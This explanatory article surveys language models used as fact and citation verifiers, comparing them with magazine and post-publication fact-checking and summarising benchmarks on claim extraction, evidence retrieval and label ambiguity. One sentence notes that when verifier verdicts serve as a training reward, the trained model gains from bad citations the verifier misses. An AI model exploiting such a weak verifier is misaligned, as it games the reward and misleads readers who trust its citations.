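# Language models as fact verifiers, and what professional fact-checkers know about how verification fails

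## What checking a text involves, and who does it

Fact-checking means finding out whether the statements in a text are true. American magazines turned it into a job in the 1920s. A more public kind, which checks politicians' claims and online rumours, spread around the world after 2000. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work too. Often they check text that another language model wrote, such as a research report with dozens of citations that no person has opened.

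A *claim* is a single true-or-false statement that someone can check on its own. The *generator* is the person or model that wrote the text, and the *verifier* is the person or model that checks it.

### Existence, support and truth

"Verification" can refer to three different checks: whether the cited source exists, whether it *supports* the claim (says what the claim says, when read in context), and whether the claim is true.

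Checking that a cited source exists takes the least work. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software for this step: a cited web address passes if the server returns the status code for a page that loaded. Checking that the source supports the claim requires reading it. In the paper's worked example, a report states that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook exists and covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so the citation fails. *SEVA* (2026), which describes a verifier model for this kind of comparison, gives an even simpler example. The claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries, and the source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The model splits the sentence, matches the 500, marks the 12 as a mismatch and proposes changing it to 8.

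None of this establishes whether a sentence is true. In 1927 The New Yorker ran a profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay that called her father a stevedore. He was a schoolteacher (McIntosh, 2025, *Trust is a fragile plant*). A writer who repeated the error today and cited the profile would have a real source that matches the sentence exactly, but the sentence would still be false. Sometimes a true sentence also cites a page that never mentions the matter.

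Some researchers deliberately separate whether a source supports a claim from whether the source is correct. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs people who rate whether a model's answer reflects its source to ignore whether the source itself is correct or trustworthy, because a separate task will deal with that. Other work uses looser labels. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues scored research reports by 14 models on Link Works, Relevant Content and Fact Check. Fact Check compares a claim with the text of the cited page. It gives a point if the page supports the claim, and none if the page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain. A false claim copied faithfully from a bad page would pass. Among the leading models, links worked more than 94 per cent of the time and "factual accuracy" ranged from 39 to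 77 per cent, but the second figure measures support, so the share of true claims in those reports could be higher or lower.

Benchmarks can also omit the first question. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that those for research agents (models that search the web and write cited reports) test whether a page supports a claim, but not whether the page exists. It reports that 3 to 13 per cent of the cited web addresses are invented.

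### Checking before publication

*Pre-publication checking* means going through a text line by line before it appears, with the power to have it changed. Before anyone had this job, the New York World opened a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play in 1913, which handled complaints and recorded which staff made mistakes but did little to stop errors before publication. *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (Fabry, 2017) traces pre-publication checking to Time, which first appeared in 1923. Nancy Ford joined the magazine that year as a secretarial assistant and clipped newspaper articles for the writers. Soon she was verifying names, dates and basic facts in their finished copy, relying mainly on the information desk of the New York Public Library.

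By August 1927 Time had a written procedure for checking. The checker put a dot over each word once she had dealt with it. The dot was red if a reference book or similar source confirmed the word, black if the source was a newspaper, and green if nobody could check the word or she had accepted it on the author's authority. The colours showed how good the evidence was, which a plain tick would not have done. According to Dickey's *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019), The New Yorker began rigorous checking the same year, after it published a profile of Edna St. Vincent Millay and her mother threatened to sue for libel.

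All of Time's early checkers were women and its writers were at first all men, so the job meant contradicting people with more standing. Ford remembered this as the fun of the job. In the early 1940s Patricia Divver, who ran the research department, widened the job by teaching her staff to ask whether the separate facts made sense together. The same concern persists in Dickey's objection to the whole practice of fact-checking, which is that an article can pass every check and still be wrong in its assumptions or conclusions.

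At The New Yorker, an article reaches the checker as a galley, a typeset proof. The checker first asks the writer how the piece came together and collects the sources, including books, clippings and phone numbers. Since the end of a long libel case over quotations in a profile by Janet Malcolm, the checker also collects the writer's notes, tapes and transcripts. Canby (2002), then head of the department, said in his lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker* that the checkers then "take the piece apart and put it back together again". If the writer relied on a geological survey report, the checker reads the report to see whether the writer read it correctly. The checker also contacts the people and organisations in the piece, unless there is a good reason not to. On the phone, the checker goes over the information in a quotation but never reads the quotation aloud, because people who dislike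 how they sound tend to say they meant something else. Some sentences stay as they are, others get an "according to" or a conflicting account, and statements that nobody can verify are usually cut. At a closing meeting, the checker takes the remaining queries to the writer and the editor, and the editor makes the final decision.

Checkers read the geological report to see whether it supports the text, and they make the phone calls to find out whether the text is true. Canby routinely wanted both the notes and the call because "notes can be wrong", and McIntosh, who now heads the department, describes the calls as a kind of re-reporting. The checker can learn from a call whether a statement is based on years of study, personal experience or a half-remembered book.

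Checking is expensive. The New Yorker's checking department has about thirty people, up from eight, and with a few exceptions they check everything the magazine publishes, including, according to Canby, the cartoons, the poetry and the table of contents. Few publications have done the same. Many large American consumer magazines used to employ full-time checkers, but Poynter (2012) found that a checking department had come to be considered a luxury and that Newsweek had been without one for more than 15 years. WIRED still has one. In WIRED's *AI Just Isn’t Right* (2026), Meghan Herbst, who works there, describes a process of line-by-line annotation, primary sources wherever possible, and an ethical and legal review.

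### Fact-checking after publication

*Post-publication fact-checking* means publishing a verdict on a claim that is already in circulation. In the United States, it grew out of journalists' regret. Many felt they had let deceptive advertisements go unchallenged in the 1988 presidential race, and the run-up to the Iraq War deepened that regret. Snopes began in the 1990s by checking urban legends. FactCheck.org, a full-time political fact-checking site at the University of Pennsylvania, followed in 2003.

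The number of such sites then grew very quickly, from 11 in 2008 to 424 in 2022, according to the census kept by the Duke Reporters' Lab (2023). The lab's latest count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), found 437 active projects in 116 countries as of June 2026. It also found that 2025 was the worst year so far, with ten projects opening and more than thirty stopping. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme early that year, and The Washington Post gave up its Fact Checker column after almost two decades. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62 per cent had ten or fewer full-time employees, so a typical one is much smaller than The New Yorker's checking department.

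Magazine checkers and post-publication fact-checkers both respect evidence, but their daily work has little else in common. A magazine checker covers every claim in one text and can get a sentence changed before any reader sees it. A post-publication fact-checker has to choose among a vast number of claims by other people, has no right to see anyone's notes, and cannot unpublish what is false. McIntosh regards this choice as an editorial act, which makes post-publication checking less neutral than some of its practitioners would like to think. That seems fair, but the network's code of principles requires members to document their sources thoroughly enough for others to replicate the findings. Magazine readers get no such record and cannot see the checking behind a well-made correction.

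Like a magazine checker, a model that checks a report before anyone reads it has to check a whole text that can still be changed. But like the other kind of fact-checker, it usually has to rely on published sources and can't telephone anyone.

### How a model checks a text

Checking by hand is laborious, which is why there is interest in automating it, according to Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2024) in *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models*. Automated systems share an outline that predates today's models. ClaimBuster, an early system, had one component to collect documents, one to spot claims, one to match them against claims that fact-checkers had already judged, and one to find evidence and deliver a verdict. In a review of 199 papers, *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) describe much the same stages,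 with a written explanation at the end.

The first step in checking a text is to extract its claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking what peer reviewers write about a scientific manuscript, uses a small model to break each review into single claims. The next step is to find evidence, which may mean searching the web or a fixed collection, or just opening the page that the text cites. *Peerify* tries giving the verifier either the whole manuscript or only the passages that a search step ranks highest. The passages are shorter to read, but the verifier then depends on the search having picked the right ones.

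The next step is to compare the claim with the evidence. *DeepSciVerify* (2026), which tests citations in scientific writing, starts by giving a language model a short instruction, a claim and the abstract of the cited paper. The model must choose one of three verdicts and give its reasoning: the abstract supports the claim, the abstract contradicts it, or there is *not enough information*. The third verdict applies when the evidence found neither supports nor refutes the claim. The claim may well be true, and another source might show it.

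A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a false claim (a *miss*), which leaves an error in the text, or reject a true one (a *false alarm*), which wastes somebody's time or gets a good sentence removed. In the research literature, "false positive" can mean either one, depending on whether the verifier's job is to approve claims or to catch errors. How often each happens, and how that depends on the number of false claims in the text, has to be measured. Mistakes at an earlier step are harder to notice, because a claim that the extraction step overlooks gets no verdict at all.

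Systems that follow this outline differ mainly in what they consult and how they judge. The simplest skip the search for evidence and have the model answer from what it learned in training. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) mentions an early test of this kind, in which GPT-3.5 judged statements from the political site PolitiFact without any added context. This method is quick, but it leaves a person nothing to inspect except the model's answer, and the training doesn't cover events after a certain date. Retrieving evidence was already standard in the best systems by then. A model with search can look for documents on a claim and judge it against what it finds, which at least makes a verdict on recent events possible.

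Another variant uses a small classifier trained only to judge whether evidence supports a claim. *VERISCORE* (2024) used a large model to produce about 13,400 worked examples, then trained open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on them, which is small by current standards. One model extracts the claims and another decides whether the evidence supports them. Running the pair costs far less than sending every sentence to a large commercial model. However, the classifier learns only to judge how two pieces of text relate, so if the evidence is wrong, its verdict will be too.

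A model can also grade against a written rubric, a list of criteria that it scores one by one. Leung and colleagues use a rubric with separate entries for whether a source is relevant to a claim and whether it supports the claim. When six models applied the rubric to 624 pairs of claim and citation, they disagreed about relevance in 263 cases and about support in 115. The relevance disagreements arose most often where a source was on the right topic but the facts were wrong, so the models were letting their answer on one criterion affect their answer on the other.

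Fact-checking organisations already use such verifiers, mostly to assist people. The British charity Full Fact has built tools, now used in more than 40 countries, that search social media posts and podcast transcripts for claims for people to investigate. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53 per cent of organisations had incorporated AI tools into their work, most commonly for research. Seventy-three per cent expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and 6 per cent expected it to lead. Vykopal and colleagues find that researchers also generally see these systems as aids to human decisions. Members of the public may be less cautious. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* observes that users increasingly turn to AI to verify content for themselves.

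AI developers and researchers use verifiers with less supervision. They have them check the citations in model-written reports, as Onweller and colleagues did after reviewing 50 to 100 of the verifier's judgments by hand, and they use the verdicts to rank models on benchmarks of factual accuracy. They also use the verdicts as a reward in training, so the model being trained is rewarded for each bad citation the verifier misses.

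## Deciding what has to be checked and what each claim says

Checking a text starts with finding its claims. New magazine checkers learn to do this by underlining every fact on the proof, and they end up underlining almost every word.

Quotations and opinions can also contain factual claims. Suppose a profile quotes a man as saying that his aunt was the best mayor the town had in the fifties. Nobody can check "best", but a checker can find out whether she was mayor, whether that was in the fifties, whether he is her nephew and whether he said it. Similarly, a critic who calls a film a disappointing second feature is also claiming that the director made exactly one feature before it.

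Sometimes it is unclear what would make a claim true. Suppose a sentence gives the length of Lake Victoria's shoreline, which has bays within bays. A surveyor with a one-kilometre ruler cuts across inlets that a hundred-metre ruler would follow, so the shorter ruler gives a longer shoreline. On many coasts, the measured length is roughly proportional to the ruler's length raised to the power 1 − D, where D is a number between 1 and 2 that is higher for more crinkled coasts. If D were 1.2, a ruler a tenth as long would add about 58 per cent to the measured length. The total also depends on whether the surveyor includes islands. Two reference books can therefore print very different figures without either being wrong, and consulting a third won't settle the matter. The checker has to find out how the writer's source measured the shore, and may ask the writer to mention the method in the sentence.

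### How software extracts claims

Software that checks a model's answer has to break it into a list of claims. The best-known early method is from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which split model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and compared each with Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that are supported. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 facts on average and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

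InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5. Those systems are long out of date, but the method is still used. It relies on the assumptions that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. The assumptions hold less well for most other text.

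A successor from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, does more than split. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, use its instructions to extract claims in five steps. An invented passage shows what each step does: "Ana Reyes became mayor of Alder in 2020. A year later she reopened the town's beautiful old swimming pool, and it now draws more visitors because entry is free." For the second sentence, the steps go like this:

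1. Split it into single statements. She reopened the pool a year later, the pool is beautiful, the pool is old, it draws more visitors, and entry is free.
2. Replace pronouns and incomplete names. "She" becomes Ana Reyes and "the pool" becomes the swimming pool in Alder.
3. Restore time, cause and comparison. "A year later" becomes 2021, and the "because" needs a claim of its own. "More visitors" needs something to compare with, which the passage doesn't give, so the software has to guess that it means more than before the pool closed.
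4. Add what the sentence takes for granted. A pool can only reopen if it had closed.
5. Ask whether anyone could check each statement, and revise or drop the ones that nobody could. "Beautiful" goes, and so does "old" unless the text gives a date.

The passage could mislead even if every remaining claim is true. Perhaps the previous mayor paid for the repairs and set the opening date. The passage gives Reyes the credit, but the list contains no claim that she deserves it. Or perhaps Alder closed its two other pools in 2021, and the swimmers had nowhere else to go. The passage leaves that out, so there is no claim about it to check. A verifier would have to know about the closures already to doubt the claim about free entry. Patricia Divver's question at Time, whether the separate facts made sense together, is hard to ask once the facts are on separate lines.

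Extractors often lose even the information that a list of claims could preserve. Liu and colleagues had four people read 451 claims that SAFE, an older extractor, had taken from model answers. About 13 per cent were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 per cent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE's claim left out the condition. On average, each answer also contained 1.24 relations of time or cause that appeared in none of the claims.

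These losses affect the verdicts. In a second set of answers, chosen because extraction often failed on them, people repaired the incomplete claims by hand, and Liu and colleagues ran the same verifier before and after the repairs. The verdict changed for 24.9 per cent of the repaired claims. Far fewer were judged supported and many more contradicted, so careless splitting makes the generator look more accurate than it is. *VeriFact* reduces the problem by using three models to check the claims for defects and then rewriting them. On these difficult answers, 22.5 per cent of its claims were still incomplete, compared with 56.7 per cent for SAFE and 70.4 per cent for the FActScore method.

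Extra passes also take time. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that ordinary split-and-check scoring can take 100 seconds or more for one answer. They trained a small model to extract and verify claims in a single pass.

Guessing, as in step 3, is risky when a sentence has two plausible readings. For example, a sentence saying that AI advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies may mean both at each company or one at each. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extractor that sets a sentence aside unless it judges that a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the context. It sets aside the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This seems the right approach for a checker, provided that somebody then reviews those sentences.

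One comparison tested Claimify against other claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. For both Claimify and VERISCORE, about 99 per cent of the extracted claims followed from the source text. But Claimify's claims covered 87.6 per cent of the checkable information and VERISCORE's only 56.1 per cent, so a tool can extract claims faithfully and still miss nearly half of what could be checked.

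Splitting also has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but it also implies that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore stopped looking for the smallest possible claim and asked whether adding context would change the verdict. In their example, John Smith, a guest on a podcast episode about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier might judge it false after finding that he opposes healthcare regulations.

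Claimify did best on this test, but with Google as the search engine, adding the full context changed the verdict for 11.5 per cent of its claims. For another 7.9 per cent, the verdict stayed the same, but the evidence found for the short claim didn't support the full one. This can happen when a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" finds evidence about a designer of buildings, but the text meant the architect of an immigration policy.

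People don't find this easy either. Three annotators labelled whether each sentence in the Copilot answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement in the first practice round was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements and practised again.

### Why some claims count for more

A magazine checker mostly avoids deciding which claims matter by checking all of them. The results can be comic, as in an anecdote of Otto Friedrich's that Dickey retells in a history for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). A news magazine sent a checker to find some facts for a story on the Middle East. The deadline came with no answer, and the furious editor rewrote the story so that it didn't need them. A week later the checker cabled from jail. The police had arrested him while he was measuring the wall outside King Farouk's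 palace (fifteen feet), and he had just finished counting the names in a Middle Eastern Who's Who (38,522).

Organisations that check claims in circulation can't check all of them. Tools like Full Fact's can find claims, but somebody has to decide which ones deserve an investigation. Researchers have built systems that rank claims by public interest, potential harm or relevance to a topic. Metropolitansky and Larson regard such rankings as subjective, and their system, Claimify, selects claims only by whether they can be checked.

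Importance is easier to define when a model is answering a question, because some claims answer the question and others don't. Counting all claims equally produces odd scores. For example, an answer with one claim that directly answers the question and nine asides scores 90 per cent if only the direct answer is wrong. It gets the same score if only one aside is wrong, though it is then far more useful.

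Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured this with 6,733 questions. They had a model write an answer to each, then make one version with the key information removed and another with it falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified answer replaces Apache with Sioux and changes almost nothing else. Falsifying the key information lowered the FActScore by only about 5 to 7 per cent, and removing it made almost no difference. The small drop from falsification is unsurprising, because answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers the score by about 4.5 points.

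Giving the direct answer more weight helps. If it counts as much as the nine asides together in the ten-claim example, the answer that gets it wrong scores 50 per cent, and the one that gets only one aside wrong scores about 94. No finite weight brings the first score to zero, though, and a reader who wanted to know one thing might feel that it should be zero. Wanner and colleagues also offer a yes-or-no test, in which a model labels the claims that are vital to the question and the answer fails if any of them is unsupported.

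A score based only on the claims in an answer does not measure what the answer leaves out. *VeriFact* therefore adds recall, the share of a reference list of relevant facts that the answer covers. When asked why English is not the official language of the United States, one model replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. All of its claims were correct, but its recall was 34 per cent. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures recall, and weights the facts on the reference list by importance. Both measures depend on the quality of the list, which someone has to compile for every question.

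### Claims with a date and a rank

The truth of many claims depends on the date. A statement about who runs a company may be right in January and wrong in June. The *reference time* is the date for which the verifier has to judge the claim. If a benchmark doesn't specify it, each label is valid for the day the annotator searched, and the verifier doesn't know which day that was.

Niwa and colleagues published a Japanese benchmark in October 2026, JSFactCheckBench, that records the date and importance of each claim. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. The extraction steps described above yielded 1,913 usable claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim against pages from approved websites, which took about nine minutes and cost $7.50 per claim.

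The annotators also ranked each claim by its relevance to the question. If the question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "it is free" would be a main claim, a remark about hospital charges would be supplementary, and one about the colour of Japanese fire engines would be irrelevant. Only a quarter of the claims were main ones, and 65 per cent were supplementary.

Of the claims that the evidence could settle, 21 per cent were false, and the share was nearly the same for main and supplementary claims. The generators were mostly models from 2023 and 2024, so that figure is weak evidence about current ones. The verdict was "not enough information" for 29 per cent of all claims. The annotators also found 175 claims (9 per cent) that nobody could check even in principle, such as an assertion that a budget is large, with no figure or comparison. A small model, Llama 3 8B, did the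 extraction, and the last extraction step should have caught these claims.

Six models then acted as verifiers. Four were open Japanese models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5 and a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1. The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. A verdict's F1 score combines how often the model gives it to claims that deserve it with how often the verdict is correct when the model gives it. Random guessing scores a macro-F1 of 0.313.

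The first three columns of figures in the table show macro-F1 with the reference time stated. The last two show accuracy when the model sees only the claim and the text of the page that settles it.

| Verifier | Deciding passage given | Passage plus question and full answer | Choice of up to ten pages | Accuracy, main claims | Accuracy, supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.684 | 0.350 | 0.521 | 0.563 | 0.687 |
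| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.666 | 0.352 | 0.622 | 0.697 | 0.754 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.370 | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.745 | 0.334 | 0.584 | 0.648 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.747 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.761 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.670 | 0.770 |

Without evidence, none of the six models scored above 0.60. Giving them the deciding passage raised every score considerably and brought the scores close together. The scores spread out again when the models had to find the passage among several pages. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost some accuracy when given a whole page instead of the passage, but almost no more when given several pages. Even the hardest condition was easier than real fact-checking, because the supplied text always contained the deciding passage.

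Scores dropped most when the models also saw the question and the full answer from which the claim was taken. The four open models fell to roughly the level of guessing. LLM-jp-4 called 54 per cent of claims supported when it saw only the claim and the passage, but 93 per cent when it also saw the answer. Although instructed to use the answer only to work out what the claim meant, the small models seem to have treated it as evidence for the claim. Withholding the context can also lead to a wrong verdict, though, as the John Smith example shows. The commercial models did much better with the context, so it is probably safe to give it to a strong model but risky to give it to a small one.

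Stating the date changed scores by at most 0.063. It raised Llama-3.1-Swallow's score when the model had to choose among pages, but slightly lowered Qwen3-Swallow's when the model was given the deciding passage. The date made no significant difference under any condition for half of the models, although the answers to 46 per cent of the questions could change over time.

All six models were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. The mix of true, false and undecided claims was almost the same in both groups, so it cannot explain the gap. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy overall but ranked fourth on the main claims, which a reader would care about most.

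### When people and models read a claim differently

Benchmarks are built on the assumption that each claim has one correct verdict. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens when a claim doesn't have one. They drew statements from 14 benchmarks, each paired with a document that may or may not support it. A model first screened the statements without the documents and discarded about 42 per cent as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" refers to.

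After further filtering, 1,749 examples remained. Four strong models judged them, and at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label on 40 per cent. Three model judges then read the reasoning behind the disagreements and passed on only the cases where all three found it sound. The researchers inspected the remaining 344 examples themselves. They classed 159 as ambiguous and 117 as mislabelled, and found that the model was wrong in the other 68.

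The judges had already removed the disagreements with weak reasoning, so the remaining ones don't show that a model which disagrees with a human label is usually right. Ambiguous and mislabelled examples made up 16 per cent of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against treating that figure as the error rate of the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data and did not inspect every example. Still, two people who read the same disputed example agreed only 52 per cent of the time at first.

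The most common problem, found in 38 per cent of the ambiguous examples, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. In 30 per cent, the wording could be read in more than one way. Another 20 per cent depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. Ten per cent involved numerical precision, such as whether a source giving a figure of 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. The shoreline of Lake Victoria would also fit in this last category.

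Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed how the nine verifiers ranked. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, dropped from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second, and its score rose from 72.7 to 85.4. On the ambiguous examples alone, o1 scored 9.4, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. These scores are low partly because an example could enter the ambiguous set only if a strong model had disagreed with its label.

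Newer models that can search the web still disagree about claims people ask them to check. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, in the version with data up to July 2026, reports five models' verdicts on 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz's fact-checking platform. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, with an older Claude model replacing Fable 5 where it gave no usable answer. Each model rated each claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False as of the date the user submitted it. The models were not unanimous on 63 per cent of the 997 claims that had all five verdicts.

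Lenz runs a fact-checking product, so it has an interest in showing that one model is not enough. The 63 per cent measures how often the models disagreed, not how often they were wrong. The study has no correct verdicts to compare with, and five models that agree can all be wrong. Much of the disagreement was also slight. On 40 per cent of the claims, the verdicts were only one label apart, such as True and Mostly True. On 23 per cent they were at least two labels apart, including 3 per cent where the verdicts included both True and False.

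Lenz argues that at least one model must have erred on every claim where the models disagreed, since only one label can be the most correct. This argument holds only if the labels have sharp boundaries and the claim has one meaning. The claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" was among those with the widest spread of labels. Gemini rated it True, GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonar rated it False, and the other two models rated it Mostly True. Its truth depends on whether "illegal" means that no state recognises the ownership of people or that every state has a law that punishes it. A magazine checker would ask the writer which was meant, but the models had to pick one of the five labels.

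## Finding evidence and judging sources

Once a checker knows what a claim says, they ask "How do we know?", often several times in a row. John McPhee's essay *Checkpoints* (2009) gives an example. The physicist John Wheeler had told McPhee that during the Second World War a Japanese balloon carrying fire bombs drifted across the Pacific, landed on the reactor in Washington State that was making plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and shut it down. McPhee put the story in a piece for The New Yorker. His checker, Sara Lippincott, could find only people who had heard it secondhand. Her search eventually led to the man who had managed the reactor site. He wasn't at home, and with minutes left before press time, Lippincott got the police to track him down. He confirmed that a balloon had shut down the reactor, but said it had hit a power line and not the reactor itself. Inside Science's *Japanese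 Balloon Attack Almost Interrupted Building First Atomic Bombs* (2016) dates the incident to 10 March 1945.

Asking more people who had only heard the story would not have corrected it, even if they all agreed. This is why checkers prefer a *primary source*, the origin of the information, such as a court judgment, a dataset, a recording or a person who was there. Every retelling can add an error. Books are less authoritative than they look, because publishers seldom check them and leave accuracy to the author.

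A single newspaper story is weak evidence too. News Literacy Matters, a teaching site at the City University of New York, quotes the journalist Virginia Heffernan on how magazine checkers worked in the days of microfilm. They told cautionary tales about errors that began in The New York Times or The Washington Post and became permanent because a checker had relied on one story. Checkers were supposed to find the story and then search the next few days' papers for a correction.

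Several reports of an event are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose a newspaper is four times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't. If the odds start even, three reports by journalists who each investigated independently raise them to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4). If two of the papers rewrote the first paper's report, the odds rise only to 4 to 1.

Checkers use the telephone to confirm facts that nobody has written down. The actor Daniel Radcliffe, who was playing a checker on Broadway, once helped The New Yorker check a restaurant review by phone. The restaurant told him that the dip contained no adobo and that the grasshopper on the tostada was toasted, not fried. Meghan Herbst of WIRED gives examples from her own work, including the wording of a sign at a border crossing and whether a particular Los Angeles intersection had a Burger King in 1979.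 A model that searches the web can look for primary sources and corrections, but it will not find facts like these unless somebody has put them online.

### How fact-checkers read a website

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites. The participants thought aloud, had a few minutes for each task, and could leave the page to search as they normally would.

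In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group with perhaps 200 to 500 members, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task was about minimumwage.com, which describes its sponsor as a nonprofit research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind both the site and the sponsor. In a third task, participants had to find out who paid the legal costs of nine schoolchildren who had sued California over teacher tenure. It was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

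The researchers scored the quality of each conclusion. These are the averages:

| Task | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging the Academy's site | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding who is behind minimumwage.com | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Finding and confirming who paid for the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

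Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Half of the historians wavered between them, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College. The fact-checkers did well because they left the page after about half a minute on average and opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. Most of the historians stayed and studied the page. Seven of them commented on the reference list under the College's article, generally as a sign of reliability, although it included two blog posts and an online dictionary. A model-written report with dozens of citations can seem reliable for the same reason.

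Speed was only part of the explanation. On the lawsuit task, the students were the fastest to find Welch's name, taking 1 minute 42 seconds on average, and the fact-checkers were the slowest, at 2 minutes 8 seconds. The fact-checkers spent longer reading the search results before clicking, and they confirmed the name elsewhere. One student took it from a site run by a teachers' union without checking further.

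One historian failed at this task by following the rule about primary sources. He went straight to the original court brief and spent nearly three of his five minutes reading it, but it never mentioned Welch. A primary source helps only if it contains the answer, and a newspaper is often a quicker way to find out which document does.

The samples were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. The scoring also gave credit for established newspapers, so it rewarded people who already knew which outlets to trust. Still, the differences on the first two tasks were large and point to a weakness in some automated checking. A model that receives only the text of a cited page is like a participant who never leaves the site. It can tell whether the page supports a claim, but it would have to run another search to find out who is behind the page.

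### When the evidence contains the answer

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), compares models that were given evidence with models that had to find it. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, judged between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answer that they didn't have enough information. The labels are: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire (false and ridiculous). The results below are for 6,137 claims.

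The main measure is again macro F1, here averaged over the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If *precision* is the share of the model's uses of a label that match PolitiFact's, and *recall* is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matches, the label's F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. In the best run, Pants on Fire had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.64, which gives an F1 of 0.78. The other five labels scored between 0.91 and 0.97, and macro F1 was 0.92.

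With no evidence and no search, the standard models scored only 0.14 to 0.32. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did little better. Three of the four improved on their standard counterparts, by 0.06 on average, and the other was 0.03 worse. Search and supplied evidence made more difference, as the scores of four models show:

| Model | No evidence | Web search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
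|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

DeVerna and colleagues call the overall gain from search moderate, but OpenAI's search models improved greatly while Google's got slightly worse. Google's models almost never cited a page, so it is doubtful that they used search much. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99 per cent of the cited sources had a "generally credible" rating from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The sources also leaned politically left, and the study could not determine whether the models, their search tools or the web itself caused this.

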